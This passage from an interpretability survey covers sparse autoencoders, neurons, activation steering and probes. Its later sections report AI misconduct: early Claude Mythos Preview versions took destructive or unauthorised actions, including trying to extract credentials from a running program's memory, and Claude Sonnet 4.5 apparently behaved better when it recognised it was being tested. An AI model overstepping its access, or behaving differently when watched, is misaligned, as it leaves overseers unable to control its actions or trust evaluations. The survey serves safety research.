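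The theory can also identify when a feature is active without identifying its direction. If "pet" is always active alongside "dog", then pet + dog equals 1.5·pet + (dog − 0.5·pet). Both codes have the same two active latents, so the data can't determine whether the direction for "dog" is dog or dog − 0.5·pet. This ambiguity wouldn't harm a detector, but it could matter for steering.

The claim that SAE latents are the model's own features depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. If a direction stood for one feature, adding the vector at a greater strength should only have increased the same effect.

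### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them requires no extra training, doesn't depend on an SAE's random seed, and leaves no reconstruction error.

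Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, worked on the early evidence for superposition but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its architecture, and judged 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. As Cammarata understood superposition, smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

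Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures seem to arise because a neuron's job grows gradually during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the cutoff for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

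Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. They come from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage when the alternatives were random text. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

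Random text is an easy comparison for both neurons and SAE latents, and the descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, because they produce most of a neuron's effect on the model.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the output rather than which inputs activate it. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its output makes sense even though its inputs make it look like a mixture. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons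 contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. How sparse the neurons are depends on the measure. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.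 Even if each neuron has a clear function, a person could not read an explanation of one token that involves 286,000 of them.

The same post points out that Goodfire's 92.2% figure excludes an expert that processes every token. With this expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. The post does not yet include that check for the model Goodfire used, or a test of Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

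### What clear neurons would mean for superposition

If most neurons each represent a single feature, the original argument for SAEs is much weaker for MLP neurons, where Bricken and colleagues first applied it. There would be few mixed features to separate, and an SAE would add its own errors to activations that were already interpretable.

Unlike the MLP layers, the residual stream has no neurons of its own. inneratom-ai's figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream with only a few thousand dimensions. These vectors have to overlap, even if each neuron has a clear role. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues for something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause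 too much interference.

Most current SAEs, including many in Gemma Scope 2, read the residual stream, so there is still reason to train them despite the new evidence about neurons. The vectors that the model's own neurons write to the residual stream provide an alternative dictionary, but it covers only what the MLPs add, not what the attention heads add. In early safety tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered models about as well as trained methods.

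## Steering a model by changing its activations

Researchers can use a direction found by a probe or an SAE to change a model's activations as well as to read them. A program changes the residual stream vector at some or all tokens after a chosen layer, and the later layers continue from the changed vectors. The model's weights stay the same. Researchers can use steering to control a model or to test whether a direction has the effect that its label suggests. The evidence on both uses is mixed.

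### Adding, removing and clamping

Let h be an activation and d a direction of length 1. Most steering uses one of three operations:

adding a vector: h′ = h + c·d

removing a direction: h′ = h − (d·h)·d

clamping a latent: h′ = h + (α − z)·d

In the first, c is the strength, and a negative c steers in the opposite direction. In the third, d is a latent's decoder direction, z is the latent's current value, and α is the value the researcher wants it to have.

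Clamping looks more complicated in code. In the method of Templeton and colleagues, the program encodes the activation, replaces z with α, decodes the result, and adds back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, where ĥ is the SAE's normal reconstruction. The decoder is a weighted sum, so changing one latent from z to α changes the reconstruction by exactly (α − z)·d, and the total is

(ĥ + (α − z)·d) + (h − ĥ) = h + (α − z)·d

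The reconstruction cancels out. However badly the SAE reconstructs the activation, clamping one latent just adds a multiple of its decoder direction.

In the earlier SAE example, the activation (3, 4) gave the third latent a value of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Clamping this latent to 20 adds 15·(0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12), which gives (12, 16). If shrinkage had left the latent at 4.5, clamping it to 20 would add 15.5·(0.6, 0.8) and give (12.3, 16.4). The extra (0.3, 0.4) is the SAE's reconstruction error.

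The operations have different effects on tokens where the feature is absent. The table compares the activation (3, 4) with (4, −3), which is at right angles to the feature's direction, so its latent is 0.

| Operation | (3, 4), latent at 5 | (4, −3), latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 15·d | (12, 16) | (13, 9) |
| Clamp to 20 | (12, 16) | (16, 13) |
| Subtract 5·d | (0, 0) | (1, −7) |
| Remove d, or clamp to 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |

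Adding a vector shifts every token's activation by the same amount, while clamping sets the feature to the same level on every token. Subtracting a vector is a poor way to delete a feature, because it pushes tokens that never had the feature into negative values. Removing the direction leaves those tokens unchanged. Clamping to 0 does the same here, but in a real SAE it can differ from removing the direction. If a latent is off because another latent has absorbed its case, clamping it to 0 changes nothing, whereas removing the direction d also removes the component along d that is still in the activation.

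### Vector, layer, tokens and strength

The steering vector can come from a difference of means, a probe's weights, an SAE's decoder, or direct training to make certain outputs more likely. Directions that are good for detecting a feature are often poor for steering, so a probe's accuracy is not a reason to steer with it.

Most studies steer in the middle or later layers, though a change made very late leaves few layers to process it. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected it to contain abstract features. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used layer 16 or 20 of OLMo 3 7B, an open model.

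Researchers often steer at every token, including those in the prompt. They can instead steer only at the tokens the model generates, which leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. In both cases, attention carries the effects to later tokens.

Steering strength is the hardest setting to choose, partly because the same number has different effects in different models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that activations at the layers they steered had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A push of length 10 is therefore large in Llama but negligible in Qwen. Many SAE users instead express strength as a multiple of the latent's highest recorded value.

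Steering too strongly weakens the other features in the activation. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each at strength 5, and steering raises the first to 20. Transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. After rescaling to length 1, the second feature is at 0.24 instead of the 0.71 it would have been without steering. If the second feature recorded the user's question, the model now has a much weaker record of it. The damage can also build up, because the model predicts each new word from text that includes the garbled words it has already produced.

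The practical way to choose a steering strength is to try a range of values, score the outputs for both the intended effect and general quality, and then test the chosen value on new prompts.

### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) made steering with probes widely known. Probes on LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered the same questions. If the model represented the correct answer but still gave a wrong one, shifting its activations in the right direction might help.

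Li and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They paired each question with true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled examples. They trained a separate probe on the output of every attention head at the last token, before the head's output enters the residual stream. Many probes did no better than chance. The best, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples.

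The intervention changed only the best K heads:

new head output = head output + α·σ·θ

where θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is the strength. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15 for their main comparison. A shift of 15 standard deviations is enormous for one head, but 48 heads are less than 5% of the model's 1,024. The model applied the shift again for every token it generated.

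TruthfulQA's main score is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative, since a model could otherwise score perfectly by replying "I have no comment" to every question. The table also gives the average prediction loss on ordinary web text, where higher is worse. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions.

| Model and method | True × informative | True | Loss on web text |
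|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 31.6% | 2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 43.5% | 49.1% | 2.48 |
| LLaMA-7B, example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | not reported |
| LLaMA-7B, both | 51.4% | 53.5% | not reported |
| Alpaca | 32.5% | 32.7% | 2.56 |
| Alpaca, steered | 65.1% | 66.6% | 2.92 |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 55.6% | 2.63 |
| Vicuna, steered | 74.0% | 88.6% | 3.36 |

The well-known Alpaca result used directions fitted on half of the questions, while the steered LLaMA result used only 5%. With 5% of the questions, putting example answers in the prompt worked better than steering, and combining the two added little. Steering beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which reached 36.1%.

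Steering also lowered Vicuna's share of informative answers from about 93% to 84% (the first column divided by the second). It raised the model's loss on web text by 0.73, which means that the model gave the correct next token about half the probability it had before, on a geometric average. Raising α further produced more answers of "I have no comment", and the combined score eventually fell. Steering adds almost no computation, however, because the shift is the same at every token and can be added permanently to the model's existing offsets.

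Li and colleagues also compared steering directions, tuning the strength separately for each. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% unsteered, 31.2% when steered along a random direction, 34.8% along the probe's own weights and 42.3% along the difference of means. Steering all the heads instead of a chosen subset reached only 35.4%. The difference of means also did best in most of Marks and Tegmark's later tests.

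The same settings raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on three other sets of questions by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. This suggests that the directions captured more than the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but the gains are much smaller than the main result.

### Golden Gate Claude

SAEs gave researchers many new directions to steer with. When Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this latent turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on the bridge toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

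Other latents from the same SAEs had effects that are harder to explain as the model just talking about one topic. One was active on many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Templeton and colleagues gave the model correct code and clamped this latent to three times its maximum activation, and the model predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the latent to −5 times its maximum, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. With a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the code correctly.

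Another latent was active on functions that perform addition, including those that call another function to do the adding. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation made the model output 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Its explanation was that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

These examples are persuasive evidence that some latents affect computation in the way their labels suggest, but they were selected, and they use strengths far outside the latents' normal range. *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows that the Golden Gate latent also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the Golden Gate latent's activity has nothing to do with the bridge. Clamping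 a latent to ten times its maximum cannot show what it does at these weaker, ordinary activations.

Anthropic followed the demonstration with a more systematic study, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which used latents to try to reduce social biases. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's summary, there was a "sweet spot" of moderate steering strengths, outside which the model became less capable. They also report that steering had unintended effects, and that the texts that activated a latent did not always indicate how it would change the output.

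### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on responses that show a trait and on responses that don't. Researchers produce both kinds of response by instructing the model to show or avoid the trait. They can then steer the model with the vector, without those instructions.

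*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes a typical procedure. The experiments paired each of 20 questions with five wordings of an instruction to show the trait, which produced 100 responses. They then tested the persona vector on 20 different prompts, all neutral, with ten continuations of each. A language model scored the responses for the trait and for coherence.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured the effect of steering in three ways: a language model's rating of how strongly each response showed the trait, the dot product of the activations with the persona vector, and the model's actual decisions, such as how much money it shared. The dot product is weak evidence that steering worked, because adding a vector to an activation raises its dot product with that vector even if the model's behaviour stays the same. A change in how much money the model shares is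 much stronger evidence.

Quite different vectors can have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared a vector built to reduce sycophancy with ready-made vectors for critical roles such as "skeptic" and "judge". Selected role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in measured preference for sycophantic answers in a Gemma model and 98% in a Qwen model, despite having low cosine similarity with it. The strengths still needed tuning for the task, and a role's name only partly predicted how well its vector would work. A successful intervention therefore does not show that the vector is the only direction for the trait.

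Some traits also resist steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that models showed some traits by default, that steering could change others, and that the standard recipe found no usable direction for a third group. For some traits in the third group, a vector taken from a related fine-tuned version of the model did work. Steering towards two traits at once could make them interfere with each other, but only when both were steerable. These results conflict with the popular view that persona vectors work like independent sliders.

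### AxBench

By early 2025 there were many steering methods, but few studies had compared them on the same realistic tasks. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing them, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it.

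For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's own responses to other instructions. The detection test added harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. A detector for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, should not respond to every kind of gate.

The steering test asked Gemma to follow ordinary instructions while bringing in the concept. A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

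score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any measure gives 0 overall, so a model fails if it only talks about bridges or if it ignores the concept. Wu and colleagues generated responses to ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the strength and the other five to measure the score.

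| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
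| SAE latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Main direction among differences of random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Main direction of variation in positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained on the positive responses | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

For the prompting method, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the user's request. Prompting was easily the best method overall, especially in the larger model, where it scored about 1.07. The SAE latents scored less than a fifth as much on average. The difference of means beat the SAE latents on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

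ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to both detect a concept and produce it. It scored fairly close to prompting in one layer of the smaller model (0.633 against 0.698), but far below it in the larger model. Its training data cost less than one US cent per concept.

The methods rank very differently in the two columns. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. Using the labelled examples to choose an SAE latent raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The lower detection score was therefore largely due to choosing the wrong latent. Word counts detected the concepts almost as well as the best methods, so many of these detection tasks were not very demanding.

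Stronger steering always made responses less relevant to the instruction. In earlier layers, it also stopped helping with the concept beyond a certain point.

Wu and colleagues got worse results from clamping SAE latents (0.088) than from adding their directions (0.165). They found it odd that very small clamping values disrupted the model about as much as very large ones. Their printed formula may explain this, because it uses the encoder's raw output as z, without the offset and threshold that keep most latents at exactly 0. If their code did the same, clamping a latent to a small value would have subtracted a possibly large multiple of its direction at nearly every token.

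AxBench tests how well a method can insert a named topic into an answer. This task is almost ideal for prompting, because chat models are trained to follow such instructions. The results are weaker evidence about tasks where an instruction might not work, such as changing an internal state that the model's answers don't describe. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions often focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts, so some latents may have been judged against the wrong label.

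### Better labels

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on that last weakness. They labelled latents with tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of descriptions written by a language model. For each latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict whether a post had the tag from the share of its tokens that activated the latent. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

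They clamped each latent at 20 different strengths, from 100 to 575, and kept the error term. The model responded to 20 instructions at each strength. They used repeated cross-validation to choose each latent's best strength on some instructions and score it on others. In Gemma 2 9B, latents from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still scored better. A random sample of latents with Neuronpedia's labels did roughly as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement probably does not come from a more generous judge.

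The result shows that many latents can steer a model when they have accurate labels, but not that SAEs are as good as LoRA at producing any concept a user might want. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents and kept the best-matched labels, while AxBench started from a fixed list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's labels were also simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. The LoRA figure came from AxBench's concepts, not from a new test on the Stack Exchange tags.

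It is unclear how much the choice of steering strength contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen describe setting it separately for each latent as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report that they also chose a strength for each concept. The studies differ more clearly in how many instructions they used to choose it, with the new study using more. Filtering for latents with strong effects on the output made only a modest difference, so better labels probably explain most of the gain. Latents from very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, were not clearly better than others.

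Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using this method with a public set of SAEs. Even in Gemma, they regard steering as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than in products. When they turned up a latent for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user to drink responsibly. When they turned up one for China, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing.

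The judge also made mistakes. It gave no credit for the concept when a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, or when a "cavalry" latent turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. Scores from a language model judge may therefore miss some real effects of steering.

### Steering at more than one strength

Researchers often check a latent's label by steering with it once, at a typical strength, and seeing whether the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested what this check misses by steering with single latents and groups of latents, in both directions and across a range of strengths.

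One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on passages where the model denied having feelings because it was an AI. If the latent simply produced these disclaimers, turning it up should produce more of them. It didn't:

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the model often claimed to be "deep in contemplation and introspection" instead. The label correctly described the texts that activated the latent, but a reader would not have predicted this behavior from it.

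However, much of the text at +500 was poor. Only 12 of 96 responses were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, and the variety of words was less than half its normal level. Checks for very short outputs and simple loops found no problems. The usual automatic checks detect a word repeated many times in a row but miss repeated phrases, so a steering study that relies on them can mistake damage to the model for a change in its behavior.

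A latent in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. It also activated most strongly on AI disclaimers. Suppressing it at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of responses, but all 36 responses were written in the first person plural ("we"), up from 6% without steering. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 89% of the responses were free of heavy repetition.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three latents at once in Qwen, labelled as relating to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at the same setting left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. In 7 of 72 responses, suppressing all three left only the outline of a recipe, with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. This happened in none of 360 responses when they suppressed other groups of three latents, and in 6 of 2,400 when they pushed activations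 equally far in random directions.

The comparison with random directions rules out the simplest explanation, that any push of this size would have the same effect. It is less clear that the three latents had a special effect in combination. An equally large push on a single latent produced the codes in 1 of 90 responses, which is too few to be sure that one latent and three differ. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing one latent hard enough damaged the text about as much as suppressing three.

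These cases show that a label can fail to predict a latent's effect, but not how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept 50 latents in Qwen and found no further clear cases. They do not treat this as evidence that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths needed to change its style.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would elsewhere, and prompts cannot easily address this problem. Anthropic used steering to investigate it in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal representations related to evaluation awareness. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved moderately more.

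This suggests that recognising tests accounted for part of the model's good behaviour. Steering may instead have damaged something else, such as the model's caution. Comparing the result with steering by the same amount in random directions helps to tell these explanations apart, but random steering can also disrupt the model. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments with Qwen, strong random steering reduced the variety of words by about a third. A convincing test therefore needs to show that suppressing evaluation awareness changes behaviour more than other, equally disruptive steering does.

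### Warnings and causes in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a case where latents' labels were misleading about their effects. Early versions of the model occasionally took destructive or unauthorised actions while working on code. In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A latent related to security risks and data leaks became active when the search began and grew stronger as it continued.

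Anthropic found that latents related to transgressive actions made the action more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. When they made it less likely, this was apparently because they drew attention to the transgression, which led the model to be cautious or refuse. Where a security-risk latent works as a warning in this way, suppressing it makes the model more aggressive.

Anthropic saw a similar reversal with emotion vectors, which it built by contrasting activations on stories about characters with different emotions. It took real sessions in which the model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that action, and steered the model as it continued. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical".

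The effect probably comes from how much the model deliberated before acting. Positive emotion vectors reduced its written reasoning, while negative ones increased it, giving the model more chance to consider the risks. Even without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic called the effect of the emotions somewhat unexpected, and few people would guess from its name that a "peaceful" vector would lead a model to delete more files.

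A latent labelled "security risk" might help the model carry out a risky action, make it less likely to do so, or only indicate that the topic is present. All three kinds would have similar examples on a dashboard, but suppressing them would have different effects. A researcher who plans to suppress a latent for safety therefore has to test how increasing and decreasing its activation affects the behaviour in question, in several contexts.

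## Probes, SAEs and simpler methods on the same tasks

A linear probe needs labels for one concept, while a single SAE provides latents for thousands. If those latents are close to the model's own features, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer labels than an ordinary probe and work better on new kinds of text. Two overlapping groups of researchers tested this prediction in 2025, and ordinary probes did better in both studies. Researchers still disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. The strongest remaining argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find concepts nobody has labelled yet, though two newer tools offer another way to do this by describing activations in plain English.

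### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The tasks include deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. The researchers used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

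Their baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network. They built each SAE probe in three steps:

1. Pass the activations through a Gemma Scope SAE.
2. Find the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between positive and negative training examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those latents alone.

SAE width hardly mattered, but SAEs with a higher L0 worked better, so the researchers used the highest L0 available at each of three widths.

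With this many SAE probes to choose from, one of them will sometimes get the best test score by luck. The researchers therefore compared two hypothetical practitioners, one with only the baselines and one who also had SAE probes. Each picks the classifier with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only that classifier's test score counts. Under this rule, having an extra method can lower the test score. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88, the practitioner with the SAE probe picks it and scores 0.02 lower on the test than the one without it.

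With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since a linear probe with plenty of good data needs little help. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
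| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the first two rows, the rule picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but their test scores were no better on average. In the last two, the validation data doesn't resemble the test data, so validation scores don't reliably predict test scores. The researchers therefore compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe.

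One latent shows how an SAE probe can fail on shifted data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent does not activate on the French phrase. The latent may be a good one for the English phrase, but it was too narrow for a task that included French.

The researchers also asked a language model to rank each probe's eight latents by relevance so they could drop the irrelevant ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

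### An earlier win for SAE probes

Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. The ordinary probe used the highest value of each entry in the activation vector, which is a poor summary because single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. SAE probes that read every token won 19.6% of the time, against baselines that still read only one. When the baselines included an attention probe, which also reads every token, that figure fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from giving only the SAE probes the whole text.

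### Finding flaws in a dataset

SAEs seemed more useful for exposing bad data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When the latent was active on a sentence labelled grammatical, the label was often wrong. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the original label in 25% of cases.

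In another dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space.

Logistic regression also revealed both problems. It flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

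The SAE kept an advantage only on the CoLA sentences with wrong labels, where its single latent agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often than logistic regression did. A plausible reason is that the SAE never saw the labels in training, so its latents could not have learned the labeling errors. SAEs are also convenient for finding flaws in data, because Neuronpedia already has pages for many latents, and individual latents can reveal different flaws that a probe would merge into one score.

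### Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the classifiers on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 prompts of kinds absent from the training data. They expected a few SAE latents to capture harmful intent itself, while a linear probe might also learn accidental cues that would mislead it on unfamiliar prompts.

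| Classifier | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Much worse; could not fit even the training data | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the first row | 0.048 below the first row |

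Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on conversations in which Gemma wrote the replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Further training on such conversations closed only about half the gap between them and the linear probe.

The SAE did help the team find accidental differences between the two classes. One latent was among the best because it responded to question marks, and questions occurred in only one class. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. The team thought it could have found them by other means, given more time.

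After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless.

The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The DeepMind task was also so easy for a linear probe that no other method could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. Together, the studies still strongly support trying a linear probe first when labels for a concept are available, since an SAE will rarely improve on it.

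### Whether sparse probing is a fair test of SAEs

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to a broader reading of these results. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe restricted to a few of its latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so a negative result would not necessarily mean the SAE was poor.

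Suppose a model has no single feature for harmful intent and detects it from 500 others, such as weapons, secrecy and urgency. A perfect SAE would have a latent for each of the 500 and none for harmful intent. A probe limited to 20 latents would miss most of the evidence, while a linear probe on the full activation could use all 500 features.

Marks thought a fairer test would have a person read descriptions of the latents and decide which latents a classifier may use. Marks and others had earlier used this approach to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without data labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still thought interpretability has most to offer when nobody can collect labels that isolate the problem.

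Nanda replied to Marks that the decision had always been based on more than the probing experiment. Other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including several to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. SAEs also had many defects, such as absorption and missing features, and their few successes seemed niche or contrived. Nanda would have been happy if SAE probes had performed nearly as well as linear probes, but thought such a large gap meant the SAE had not found the right concepts.

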